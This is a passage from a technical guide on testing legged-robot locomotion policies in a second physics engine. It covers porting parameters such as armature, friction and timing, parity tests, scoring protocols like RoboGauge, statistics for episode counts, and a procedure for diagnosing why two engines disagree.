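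An experiment on the humanoid TOCABI shows the effect of such a spring. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) set up MuJoCo from measurements and manufacturer's specifications, then deliberately added a spring of 250 N m/rad to every joint. When told to walk at 0.8 metres per second, a policy trained with domain randomization did not move, and a policy trained with the paper's own method reached 0.36 metres per second. A port error that copies over a stiffness value would produce the same kind of spring.

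Torque limits also have to be carried over. Without them, the simulated robot can recover from pushes that the real motors would be too weak to handle, and the video will still look normal. MuJoCo can clamp the control input, the actuator's output force or the total actuator force at the joint. Clamping the input limits the torque of a plain torque motor, but not that of a position actuator, whose input is a target angle.

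Armature is easy to forget because some training setups work without it. Its size depends mostly on the gearbox, which multiplies the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio N:

I_armature = I_rotor · N².

A rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg m² behind a 10:1 gearbox adds 0.005 kg m² at the joint. According to NVIDIA's *Tips*, a page on simulated motors, this added inertia often exceeds all the robot's other inertias when gear ratios are very high.

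Besides slowing the joint's response, armature can decide whether the simulation is stable. Take a joint with inertia I, with no torque on it except the controller's damping, and suppose the engine applies that damping explicitly, meaning that it uses the speed at the start of the step for the whole step. With a step of length h,

q̇ₜ₊₁ = q̇ₜ − h (k_d/I) q̇ₜ = (1 − h k_d/I) q̇ₜ.

The speed decays only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so h k_d/I must stay below 2. With a k_d of 0.5 N m s/rad, a step h of 5 milliseconds and a small ankle's inertia I of 0.001 kg m², h k_d/I is 2.5 and the factor is −1.5. The joint then reverses direction at every step and moves 1.5 times as fast each time. A drift of 0.1 rad/s grows to 5.8 rad/s in ten steps, or 0.05 seconds. Adding 0.005 kg m² of armature raises the inertia to 0.006 kg m², which lowers h k_d/I to 0.42 and brings the factor to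 0.58, so the speed decays smoothly.

On screen, this looks like a fast vibration, which NVIDIA's page attributes to too little armature or a physics step too long for the gains. In the example, a 1-millisecond step would also fix it.

The calculation doesn't apply if the engine treats damping implicitly, using the speed at the end of the step instead. Damping then can't make the joint unstable at any step length. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its Euler integrator does this for damping declared on the joint, and its recommended integrator, implicitfast, also does it for damping in the engine's own actuators. Many ports compute τ in their own Python code and pass the engine only the resulting torque. The engine then has no damping term to treat implicitly, so the limit of 2 applies under either integrator.

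In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's four-legged CyberDog 2 in Isaac Gym to stand up and move about on its hind legs, then tested the policy in MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets armature to zero by default, and the policy failed when armature was also zero in MuJoCo. In the MuJoCo runs they tabulate, armature was 0.005 kg m², or 0.002 in one condition, and the robot never fell.

They don't explain the failure. The instability in the worked example could explain it, but so could other causes. Armature also accounts for only part of the difference between the two engines. With armature set to 0.002 in both, the mean squared error in turning rate was 0.15 in Isaac Gym and 0.48 in MuJoCo, although forward and sideways speed was slightly more accurate in MuJoCo. Copying the training settings exactly had produced the failure, and modelling the motor more realistically removed it.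 This matters when engineers translate a configuration like the G1's, which lists leg armature as "null". In Isaac Lab, "null" means that the value comes from the robot file, not that it is zero.

### Friction between two surfaces

Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, but engines usually store one coefficient for each surface and combine the two. PhysX offers four rules for this, listed in docs.rs' *PxCombineMode*: average, minimum, product and maximum. If the two surfaces specify different rules, PhysX uses the one later in that list. MuJoCo uses the larger coefficient unless the user has given one surface priority. For a foot with a coefficient of 0.8 on a floor with 0.4, PhysX gives 0.6, 0.4, 0.32 or 0.8, depending on the rule, and MuJoCo gives 0.8 by default.

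PhysX averages the two friction coefficients by default. A reply in the forum thread *Physics Material Properties* says that this is for compatibility and that the minimum will often be a better choice. The G1 configuration multiplies the coefficients instead and sets the floor's to 1, so the result is the foot's own value. Copying both numbers into MuJoCo gives a grippier contact whenever the foot's value is below 1, because MuJoCo uses the larger coefficient. A team that lowered the foot's friction to 0.4 for slippery-floor trials could fail to notice that the robot was still walking at 1.0. The safe course is to calculate the combined coefficient in the training engine and give both surfaces that value in MuJoCo.

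Too little friction is obvious, since the feet slide apart. Too much usually just makes the robot look good.

### Timing, scaling and history

The G1 policy acts once every four physics steps of 5 milliseconds, which is 50 times a second. If the port keeps four steps per action but uses MuJoCo's default step of 2 milliseconds, the policy acts 125 times a second and the gait becomes hurried and jittery. The physics step may differ between engines, and often should, as long as the number of steps per action changes to keep the policy's rate the same. Settings need translating even between NVIDIA's own simulators. Isaac Gym could divide a simulation step of 1/60 of a second into two substeps, but Isaac Sim has no substeps, so the port needs a step of 1/120 of a second and an action every two steps.

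Delay is the time between measuring the robot's state and applying the resulting torque. Gu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Humanoid-Gym*, trained walking policies for two RobotEra humanoids with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. Testing such policies in a second engine without delay would be easier than the conditions they were trained in. Too much delay makes the legs overcorrect and sway more and more.

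The port can go wrong in more ways at the network's input than anywhere else. Gu and colleagues give the network 47 numbers per time step, including joint angles and speeds, body tilt and the previous action, and stack the last 15 steps for a total of 705 inputs. The port has to keep these quantities in the same order and scale them by the same factors as in training. If training scaled joint speeds by 0.05 and the port passes them on unscaled, the network receives values 20 times too large and its commands jump about. If the port stacks the history newest-first when training had it oldest-first, every motion appears to run backwards. The robot may still stand, because the frames are nearly the same in either order when it is still, but it then fails as soon as it starts to move.

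According to the documentation of lav2, a project that runs Isaac Lab policies in MuJoCo, a policy is no longer being tested on the same task if its observations differ from those in training. A quick check is to put the robot into the same pose with the same velocities in both simulators, write out the two input lists and compare them entry by entry. Any entry that differs points to the line of code that produced it. Symptoms alone rarely show where the problem is. In the thread *Custom Quadruped Policy Works in IsaacLab but Fails in IsaacSim*, a spider-like robot "only wiggles slightly", although its owner had checked the time step and the gains and had tried several action scales.

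### What current tools handle

Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* explains how to run a policy trained in PhysX on Newton, which may order the joints differently. The user writes a text file that lists the joint names twice, once in PhysX order and once in Newton order. A script uses these lists to reorder the joint readings before they enter the network and the network's commands before they reach the motors. Isaac Lab's developers have tested the script on the G1, its larger relative the H1, and the four-legged ANYmal-D. The script assumes a walking task in which body readings come before joint readings. Because it matches joints by name, it can't detect a joint whose axis is reversed or whose zero position is shifted between the two engines.

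When a user exports a trained policy from AGILE, another NVIDIA toolkit, AGILE also exports a file describing the policy's inputs and outputs. A general program reads this file and sets up the observations and actions in MuJoCo, so a new task needs no new code. AGILE can also give the policy a fixed schedule of speed commands and record joint positions, speeds and torques at every step.

Both tools handle much of the error-prone interface work. But AGILE users still supply the robot's MJCF file separately, and a correct description of inputs and outputs does not protect against a wrong mass or a missing armature in that file.

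### Parity tests

The remaining mistakes are easiest to find with the policy switched off. The parity tests work best in the order below, because each adds something the earlier ones left out.

| Test | Compare | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the model | Total mass, centre of mass in the default pose | Missing or duplicated links |
| Free fall with a slow spin | Height and spin over time | Gravity, hidden damping |
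| Hold a pose with the body fixed | How far each joint sags | Gain units, motors that aren't connected |
| Step command to one joint | Direction, rise time, overshoot | Joint order and sign, gains, armature |
| Sine command to one joint | Size and lag of the motion at several frequencies | Armature, delay, torque limits |
| Steps to several joints at once | All angles and speeds | Speed limits, link inertias, self-collisions |
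| Drop onto the feet | Bounce, final height | Collision shapes, contact softness |
| Slide across the floor | Stopping distance | Friction values and how they combine |

Small differences between engines are normal, and simple formulas can be used to estimate how large they can be. A body falls 1.226 metres in half a second. An engine that updates speed before position, as MuJoCo's single-step integrators do, overshoots this distance by ½gth, where g is gravity, t the time fallen and h the step. The overshoot is 12 millimetres with a 5-millisecond step and 2.5 with a 1-millisecond step, so a centimetre of disagreement between those two does not indicate a porting error. The spin test checks for hidden damping. Isaac Sim applies angular damping of 0.05 by default and Isaac Gym applies none, so a spinning body loses about 5% of its spin per second in Isaac Sim and none in Isaac Gym.

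Holding a pose checks the stiffness gain directly, because a joint that carries 10 N m with a kₚ of 200 sags by 0.05 radians in any engine. It also catches cruder faults. In the thread *Manipulator Converted From Mujoco Menagerie Falls Under Gravity Despite High Stiffness*, a user converted a ViperX 300 arm from MuJoCo's format for use in Isaac Lab, and the arm dropped under its own weight at every stiffness setting. In the slide test, a block that starts at 1 metre per second stops after v²/(2μg). That is 8.5 centimetres with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and 6.4 centimetres with 0.8, so the test easily separates the two friction rules from the earlier example.

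Testing several joints at once is worth the extra effort because it can reveal differences that single-joint tests miss. Albardaner and colleagues sent step commands to the joints of TIAGo's arm in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim. The two simulators responded alike to steps sent to one joint at a time but differently to steps sent to several at once, even though both use PhysX. The error relative to the real arm, accumulated over all seven joints, was 114.3 radians in Isaac Gym and 152.1 in Isaac Sim. Albardaner and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Isaac Sim did not enforce the joints' speed limits.

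Isaac Gym had the lower total error, but Isaac Sim was closer to the robot on four of the seven joints. About two-thirds of Isaac Sim's error came from the last two joints of the arm. A team that compared only the totals would see that something was wrong but not which joints to check. The real arm also used a slightly different controller, with an added integral term, so some of the error in both simulators probably comes from the controller rather than the engines.

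How close a match to expect depends on the two engines. RoboVerse, a platform that wraps several simulators, aims for "physics-step parity" in its *mjlab integration (MuJoCo backend)*, so that the same model and control inputs give the same trajectory before anyone ports rewards or observations. A near-exact match is reasonable to expect there because both sides run a version of MuJoCo. Between PhysX and MuJoCo, it is reasonable only for the tests without contact. The drop and slide tests will differ somewhat even in a perfect port because the engines use different contact models.

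### How far to tune the port

Parity tests compare the test engine with the training engine, but a team with a robot can also compare it with the hardware, as Gu and colleagues did with MuJoCo. They had a leg follow a sine wave in simulation and on the robot, and after calibration the two joint trajectories were nearly identical. They then plotted angle against speed for the left knee and ankle during five seconds of walking at about half a metre per second, and MuJoCo's results were closer to the robot's than Isaac Gym's were. The sine-wave test is cleaner evidence because the walking comparison also includes the policy. Both comparisons are presented as plots without error figures. The calibration holds only for their robots' joints, so another team could reuse the method but would need its own settings.

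*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) follows the same principle with a robot whose joints form closed loops. Its MuJoCo model includes the loops and uses the same controller gains as the real robot, and the team checked the model against hardware. The paper attributes the reliable transfer of policies trained in that model to extensive measurement of the robot. Because the policies were trained in MuJoCo, it could not also serve as an independent check in this project.

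The second engine's parameters can't always match both the real robot and the training engine. For example, a policy may have been trained with zero armature when the real joint has 0.005. Using the training value isolates the effect of the engine, while using the measured value better indicates how the policy will behave on the robot. Each run takes little effort once the port exists, so it makes sense to do both.

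A port has dozens of adjustable numbers, and with enough attempts, some combination will keep the robot upright under almost any policy. Tuning the port until the policy passes therefore shows only that such a combination exists. Tuning it until a rival's policy fails would be equally uninformative.

*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a borderline case. A policy for a four-legged robot with an arm, trained in Isaac Gym, slid slowly on its feet in MuJoCo even when standing still. Raising MuJoCo's impratio setting from 1 to 100, which makes friction much stiffer, almost eliminated the slipping. The paper attributes the improvement to "unrealistic traction rather than true policy robustness". But MuJoCo's documentation recommends a large impratio to reduce unwanted slip, and a real robot standing on a dry floor doesn't creep. The new value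 may well be more realistic at standstill but give too much grip under a hard sideways push. The tracking error barely changed, from 0.113–0.123 to 0.109–0.120, so settling the question would take a direct measurement, such as pulling the standing robot sideways with a spring scale until its feet slip.

NVIDIA's guide to AGILE suggests a similar shortcut if the robot is unstable in MuJoCo, which is to multiply the controller gains by 0.3. In the armature example, that would lower h k_d/I from 2.5 to 0.75 and stop the vibration, but the armature would still be missing and the joints would be less than a third as stiff as those the policy was trained with. The change is useful as a quick experiment because it points to the gains, the armature or the time step as the likely source of the instability. Keeping it permanently would mean testing the policy on a different robot, unless the real one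 will also run at those gains.

The order of work is the main safeguard against tuning the second engine to make the policy pass. The team finishes the parity tests and any calibration, records where each value came from, and only then runs the policy. If the policy fails and someone later finds a reversed axis, they should correct it, provided that a test without the policy also shows the mistake. The correction then applies to every policy, so the ones that had already passed have to run again.

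## Running the test and scoring it

Once the two engines agree on the parity tests, the policy can run in the second engine. The team should decide what counts as a pass before that run, because a rule chosen after seeing the results can nearly always be made to fit them.

### Fixing the design first

Freezing the policy means fixing its input normalization as well as the network's weights. Many training programs rescale the network's inputs with running averages that keep updating whenever the policy runs, so the policy can accidentally adapt to the test engine. The averages should stay at their final training values. The random exploration that training adds to the actions should normally be off in both engines. The cross-engine test in *UniLab* (2026), a training system that supports two engines, ran each saved policy with no adaptation and kept the reward weights and normalization constants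 from the policy's own training engine.

The pass rule states what counts as a successful episode, how many episodes to run and the largest acceptable drop. For a walking policy, an episode might succeed if the robot stays up for 20 seconds with an average speed error below 0.2 metres per second. The rule should also specify the kind of motion required. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) compared methods in MuJoCo and left out the other measurements for one of them because its motion did not qualify as upright walking on two legs. Writing the rule down beforehand also makes an unclear result easier to admit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) registered its main tests in advance and reported that they were inconclusive.

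Each episode should start from the same joint angles and velocities in both engines and follow the same commands. Using the same random seed does not guarantee this, because the simulators may draw random numbers in a different order. It is safer to write the starting states, commands and pushes to a file that both simulators read. The robot should start with its feet just above the floor, since a foot that starts 2 millimetres below the surface may be jolted in one engine and not in the other.

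Commands can follow a fixed script or vary at random. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* tested a four-legged robot with an arm, using the same 23-second sequence of forward, backward, turning and combined motions in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo, with the arm held low, in the middle and high. A fixed script lets engineers compare the two runs second by second, but it covers few situations. *Beyond Domain Randomization* drew a new random velocity command every 10 seconds for 1,000 seconds and measured the share of the 100 segments that the robot completed without failure. This covers many more transitions between commands, but the segments are not fully independent because each begins in the state where the last one ended.

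If the policy and the engine are both deterministic, repeating an identical episode adds no information, so 200 episodes count as 200 separate tests only if their starting states, commands or disturbances differ.

Both engines should run every trial, under perturbed conditions as well as the nominal one. Otherwise, if the policy falls on slippery ground in the test engine, it might also have fallen there in the training engine. D'Elia and colleagues varied quantities such as floor friction, added mass, pushes and armature one at a time in both Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Their lowest friction coefficient (0.4) and their pushes (0.3 metres per second) were outside the ranges used in training.

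A scripted or classical controller is a useful control because it has not learned from either engine. If a hand-written trot also falls over in the test engine, the port or the trial is suspect. If the trot works but the policy fails, the task is at least possible in that engine. The control has to exercise the same contacts as the policy, so a controller that only stands still is a poor control for a running policy. *UniLab* added another kind of control by training a policy in each engine and testing both in both engines, which shows how well a policy trained in the test engine does there.

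### Replaying recorded actions

Replaying recorded actions from the training engine in the second engine, instead of running the policy there, removes the feedback that keeps the robot upright. A joint controller still pulls each joint towards its recorded target, but nothing reacts when the whole body starts to lean.

A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height l and starts a small distance x₀ from the balance point, the distance grows as

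x(t) = x₀ · cosh(t√(g/l)).

With l at 0.7 metres, an offset of 1 millimetre grows to 1.5 millimetres after a quarter of a second and 21 millimetres after one second. After two seconds the formula gives 0.9 metres, by which time the robot has fallen. Contact also increases the error, because a foot that lands slightly late changes the later forces on the robot. A long replay will therefore usually fail even if the port is excellent and the policy would have walked successfully.

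Short replays avoid most of this growth. The engineer puts the test engine into a state recorded in the training engine, plays back 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of actions, compares the motion in the two engines, and repeats this from many other recorded states. If the error is small while a leg swings but large whenever a foot lands, the engines differ in how they simulate the landing.

Replay error is still a poor substitute for running the policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* ranked 19 simulators by how accurately they predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead. That order was partly the reverse of how well the policies trained in them walked. This was a secondary finding about learned simulators, so it may not hold for physics engines.

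### What to measure besides success

An episode succeeds if it meets a threshold. A policy with feedback can get much closer to that threshold before any episode fails, because it corrects the errors that the new engine causes, often with larger movements or more torque.

*UniLab* reports a test in which a Unitree G1 humanoid flips off a wall while following a reference motion. Success meant finishing without early termination, and all 100 episodes succeeded in every combination of training and test engine. But the average joint-position error rose from 4.5 to 6.0 centimetres when the policy trained in MotrixSim moved to MuJoCo, and from 4.3 to 6.2 centimetres when the policy trained in MuJoCo moved to MotrixSim. The paper describes these differences as small, but whether they are small enough depends on how much clearance the real robot has.

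One measure can also improve while another worsens. In all six conditions that D'Elia and colleagues tabulate, the robot's linear velocity was more accurate in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym, but the mean squared error in its turning rate was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large.

Tracking error alone can miss a fault, so a team should log several quantities in both engines. With the arm held low, *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* reports a turning-rate error of 0.231 radians per second in Isaac Gym and 0.123 in MuJoCo. The error was lower in MuJoCo even though that was the simulation where the robot's feet slid.

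| Measure | How to calculate it | What an increase may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | Root mean square of commanded minus actual velocity or position | The policy has less control |
| Torque and power | Peak torque at each joint, and the sum of \|τ · q̇\| over the joints | The policy is working harder and may exceed what the motors can do |
| Foot slip | Distance a foot slides while it carries load | The policy relies on friction that the new engine doesn't provide |
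| Penetration depth | Deepest overlap, minus the overlap when standing still | The policy may be using overlap to gain speed |
| Contact impulse | Sum of fₙ · Δt over one footfall | The robot lands harder |

Impulse is easier to compare between engines than peak force. Stopping a 2-kilogram foot that lands at 1 metre per second takes an impulse of 2 newton-seconds. An engine that stops the foot in one 5-millisecond step reports a force of 400 newtons, and one that takes 20 milliseconds reports an average of 100. Impulse can also be used to check the logs, because in a steady gait the vertical impulses have to add up to the robot's weight multiplied by the time. For a 15-kilogram robot, that is about 74 newton-seconds every half second. If they don't add up, the log is missing contacts.

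Accelerations need particular care because they depend on the time step. In *PhySA*, a study of smoother humanoid walking, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) retrained their policies in MuJoCo with a coarser step of 1/60 of a second, and the measured joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. Some of that increase may be a real change in what the policies learned. To compare a frozen policy's accelerations in two engines, the engineer should sample both logs at the same rate and apply the same filter.

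Falls can also distort these averages. A policy that falls early in the hardest episodes contributes little data from them, so its average tracking error can look better than it should. Comparing only the episodes it completed in both engines avoids this, as long as the results also include the falls.

### A worked protocol: RoboGauge

In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine many of these measures in a test suite called RoboGauge. They train policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 in Isaac Gym and test them in MuJoCo.

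The suite has flat ground, waves, slopes, stairs and block-shaped obstacles. Slopes and stairs count separately for going up and going down, which makes seven terrain configurations. Every terrain except flat ground has ten difficulty levels. For example, the steps on the stairs range from 8 to 23 centimetres high. The nine randomizations are floor friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training used coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5, so the three most slippery floors are new to the policy. The robot has to reach its top speed and stop suddenly, switch abruptly between diagonal movements, and walk to a target.

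The paper's introduction mentions six metrics, but its scoring formula uses eight:

- error in linear velocity
- error in turning rate
- motor power
- joint angles beyond their soft limits
- sideways tilt
- smoothness of the motor torques
- zero-moment-point margin
- friction margin

The zero moment point is the point on the ground about which gravity and the body's accelerations have no tipping effect. Its margin shrinks as the point moves away from the centre of the feet in contact with the ground. The friction margin is the load-weighted average of 1 − ‖fₜ‖/(μfₙ) over those feet, so it reaches zero when every foot is about to slip.

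RoboGauge scales each metric to between 0 and 1, with 1 the best, and averages the worst half of the results for each kind of command. It then combines the eight into a quality score with a weighted geometric mean:

Q = (∏ mₖ^wₖ)^(1/Σwₖ).

The weight wₖ is 2 for task-completion metrics and 1 for the others. A single bad result lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. With equal weights, seven metrics at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an average of 0.80 but a geometric mean of 0.68.

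RoboGauge uses a binary search to find the hardest level a policy can pass, trying a middle level and then moving up or down depending on the result. This takes at most four tries instead of ten, but it assumes that a policy that fails one level would also fail all the harder ones. A policy passes a level if the robot reaches the target in more than 80% of runs. The main text gives five random seeds per level and the appendix three. Either way, every run has to succeed, since four out of five is exactly 80%. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would pass a level 59% of the time with five seeds and 73% with three, so the level found in any one search is fairly noisy.

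The highest level L and the quality at that level give the score for one terrain and one friction value:

S = 0.09 (L − 1) + 0.19 Q.

The level contributes up to 0.81 to the score and quality up to 0.19. The full range of quality equals about two levels, so a policy at level 7 with a quality of 0.8 scores 0.692, slightly more than the 0.687 for one at level 8 with a quality of 0.3. The final score is the average over the nine friction values and seven terrains, which evens out much of the noise in the individual searches.

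Wu and colleagues' policy scored 0.67, and three earlier methods scored 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and kept the policy with the best RoboGauge score. Because this selection used MuJoCo, the simulator can't also serve as a held-out engine for these policies.

They then checked the metrics on a real Go2, using motion capture on flat ground and 10-centimetre stairs. They tested a single policy, which had done well in training but much worse on the robot, and compared six of the eight metrics, leaving out the zero-moment-point and friction margins. On average, RoboGauge's values were closer to the real ones than Isaac Gym's. The tracking scores differed from the robot's by 0.056 in RoboGauge and 0.088 in Isaac Gym.

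That average combines opposite results for turning and linear velocity. RoboGauge was much closer to the real robot on turning (an error of 0.024 against 0.155), but Isaac Gym was closer on linear velocity (0.022 against 0.087), where RoboGauge underestimated the real robot in all four movements tested. Because this comparison used only one policy, it can show that the second engine corrected some errors of the first, but not that RoboGauge ranks policies correctly. A separate hardware comparison of four policies gives a little evidence on ranking. In 20 sideways pulls each, the policies stayed up 18, 11, 8 and 7 times, the same order as their RoboGauge scores, but on a staircase of 85 steps the second and third changed places.

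### How many episodes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 190 of 200 episodes in the training engine and 170 of 200 in the test engine. The drop is 10 percentage points. If the episodes are independent, its approximate 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = 0.10 ± 0.058,

or roughly 4 to 16 points. With the same success rates in 20 episodes each, the interval runs from −8 to 28 points, so the result is compatible with no drop at all.

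This is why "no significant difference" is a bad pass rule. Running fewer episodes makes it easier to pass. Under a better rule, a policy passes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop in success rate lies below the largest acceptable drop. Suppose that limit is 5 points and a policy succeeds in 95% of episodes in one engine and 94% in the other. With 200 episodes per engine, the policy narrowly fails because the drop could be as large as 5.5 points. With 400 per engine, the upper end of the interval falls to 4.2 points and the policy passes.

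*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for manipulation, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for resolving differences smaller than 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of ±14 points. So 100 episodes may not be enough to compare two engines unless the success rates are high or the episodes are matched.

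When every episode succeeds, the formula above wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero. The Wilson interval still works in that case. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates it for ten trials, and for ten successes out of ten it runs from 72% to 100%. For 20 out of 20, *Physical AI* uses a different method and gives a lower limit of 83.2%.

If the chance of falling in an episode is p, the chance of no falls in 100 episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.03, so 100 episodes without a fall don't rule out a fall rate of about 3%, which is one fall for every 11 minutes of walking if episodes last 20 seconds.

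Graded measures need fewer trials because they capture more information about each one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison that needed 80 trials to establish a difference from success and failure alone, but 18 with a continuous score.

### Matched episodes

If both engines run the same starting states and commands, the results come in pairs. Some episodes are hard in any engine, and that variation adds noise to the comparison if the two sets are treated as independent. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) handles this by taking the difference within each scenario, so a scenario with the same outcome both times contributes zero.

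McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the engine made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 matched episodes in the training engine and 39 in the test engine, treating the two sets of results as independent gives an interval for the drop of −2 to 26 points, which includes zero. But if six episodes changed from success to failure in the test engine and none changed the other way, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, which is fairly good evidence of a drop. If nine changed to failure and three to success, the net loss would be the same but the probability would be 15%.

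*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used this test on 20 tasks with five matched seeds each. It treated the smaller changes only as supporting evidence because their intervals were wide.

Both episodes in a pair must start from the same scene. *ChunkTrust* (2026) compared two ways of running the same manipulation policy, but some scenes failed to build and the software substituted others. Only 62 of the 100 combinations of task and difficulty kept exact pairs, so the paper restricted its paired analysis to those. Pairs can also be lost between engines if one engine rejects a starting pose because two bodies overlap. The team should then remove that episode from both sets, ideally before running the policy.

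### When the claim is about a training method

Running more episodes makes the estimate for one frozen policy more precise, but it does not show how another policy trained the same way would behave, because a different random seed can lead to a different gait. For a claim that a training method works in several engines, the relevant sample size is the number of training seeds.

Fu and colleagues show how much the result of a single run can differ from that of a comparison repeated with several seeds. Their method adjusts the penalties on rough motion during training. In one long MuJoCo run, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. When they repeated the comparison from scratch with three seeds, the reduction was 7.2% and not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

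They also tried the method in Isaac Lab with the same humanoid and task. The reduction was 2.2% with three seeds. With five seeds, it was 1.0% when they multiplied the smoothness reward's weight by 50 and 1.1% when they multiplied it by 60. None of these reductions was close to significant (p = 0.71 to 0.91). The paper concludes that the gain does not transfer between simulators and suspects that the main cause is how the engines advance time. The evidence is too weak to establish this. The replication in MuJoCo had not shown a clear gain either, so there may have been little to transfer, and three to five seeds would have revealed only a large effect. Changing a reward weight also affects only training, so the runs with new weights tested the training method, not whether an existing policy depended on MuJoCo.

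The runs with the Unitree G1 are even harder to interpret because they changed both the engine and the robot's body. The reward included a bonus for staying upright, which the policy earned only when the robot's torso was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1 stands 0.79 metres high, so it never received the bonus. After Fu and colleagues corrected the threshold, the reduction in joint acceleration was 1.7%, again not significant. They acknowledge that running the G1 in MuJoCo would have separated the effects of the body and the engine.

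They then searched 38 training settings on the G1. The best one reduced joint acceleration by 4.8%, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.04, and they rightly do not count it as a success. Even if none of the settings had any effect, 38 independent tests would have an 86% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A team that finds a promising setting in such a search should train with it again using new seeds before trusting the result.

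## Finding the cause when engines disagree

A policy can pass in the training engine and fail in the test engine for any of five reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the port | Two joints swapped | Correct the port and rerun every policy |
| Legitimate difference in parameters | The test model includes armature or linkages that the training model lacks | Measure the robot, and retrain if the training model was wrong |
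| Artifact that the policy exploited in training | A foot gains speed as the engine pushes it out of the floor | Change the training engine's settings and retrain |
| Artifact of the test engine | The engine throws an object that the robot has put down correctly | Change the test engine's settings and leave the policy alone |
| Policy close to its stability limit | The robot falls after almost any small change | Retrain for robustness |

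Disagreement alone does not show which engine is wrong, and both may be. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, the policy that made the robot's feet slide in MuJoCo also made the robot oscillate in Isaac Gym. The paper treats the oscillation as an artifact of Isaac Gym, so neither engine could serve as the reference.

Two simulators can also disagree when they share a physics engine. *PolySim* reports that a humanoid policy trained in Isaac Gym had a success rate of 100% there but 32% in Isaac Sim, although both use PhysX. A policy trained in Genesis, which has a different type of solver, reached 72% in Isaac Sim. When simulators with the same engine disagree this much, it makes sense to check the robot model, settings and interface code before the contact solver.

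A team may have good reason to trust one engine more, for instance because it has checked that engine's robot model against hardware, as *Too Much of a Good Thing* did with MuJoCo. The other engine is then the first place to look for the cause. But a hardware check of ordinary walking gives little evidence of how accurately the trusted engine simulates a stumble or a slip.

### A procedure in five steps

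The first step is to repeat the parity tests, because they take little time and the first round may not have covered the poses, speeds and loads at which the policy failed. If the robot fell while crouching, the engineer can hold that crouch in both engines and compare how far each joint sags. A mismatch means either a port error, such as swapped joints, or a legitimate difference in parameters. If the engines use different values for armature, the engineer needs to measure the real robot to find out which is realistic. In the tests by D'Elia and colleagues, the unrealistic value was the training engine's default.

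Next, the scripted controller attempts the same trial in the test engine. If it fails too, the port, the trial or the test engine may be at fault. If it succeeds, the network's inputs may still be wrong, because the scripted controller doesn't use the code that prepares them.

Running a learned policy that is already known to work also tests that code. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* used such a policy for ANYmal D. It scored 0.942 in the paper's hand-built MuJoCo model, where perfect walking scores 1 and standing still scores 0.069. An error in the port was therefore unlikely to be the reason other policies fell over in the same model.

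If checks find no fault in the port or the trial, the engineer runs a matched episode in both engines and looks for the first moment when the motions differ by more than expected from the parity tests. Later differences often result from the first. At the growth rate in the earlier pendulum example, a robot that is visibly 10 centimetres off balance may have been only 5 millimetres off a second earlier, a few steps before anything looked wrong.

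| Where the motions first part | Where to look |
|---|---|
| At the first step, before anything touches | Observations, joint order, action scaling |
| While a limb swings freely | Armature, link inertia, controller gains |
| When a motor reaches its limit | Torque and speed limits |
| At a touchdown or impact | Contact softness, overlap correction, collision shapes |
| While a loaded foot or a gripped object slides | Friction values, friction model |
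| Gradually, at no particular event | Time step, damping, a policy with little margin |

The fourth step is to change one setting at a time in each engine, starting with the time step, the number of solver iterations and the contact stiffness. According to *Physical AI*, the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and constraint softness determine which artifacts a training algorithm can find, so these settings are worth varying.

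If making the training engine more accurate breaks the policy there, the policy probably relied on an artifact of that engine. If making the test engine more accurate lets the policy work there, the test engine's inaccuracy probably caused the failure. If neither happens, the two contact models may differ in a way that no setting removes, or the port may contain a mistake that the parity tests missed.

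In this test, a policy close to its stability limit can look as if it is exploiting the engine, since it may fall after any change. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by making changes in the training engine that should hardly matter, such as adding 2% to the robot's mass or giving it a light push. A fragile policy falls after these as well. A policy that tolerates them, but falls when the engine separates overlapping bodies more slowly, is probably exploiting that separation.

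A shorter time step does not expose every exploit. For the hypothetical stamping robot, halving the step halves how deep the foot can sink, but the engine also clears the overlap in half the time, so the rebound can be just as fast. Limiting how fast the engine separates bodies would reveal this exploit much more reliably.

If the cause is still unclear, running the policy in a third engine can help. If the policy works there, the test engine or the port to it becomes more suspect. If it fails there at the same event, the training engine does. Agreement between two engines is weak evidence, though, because they may share an approximation.

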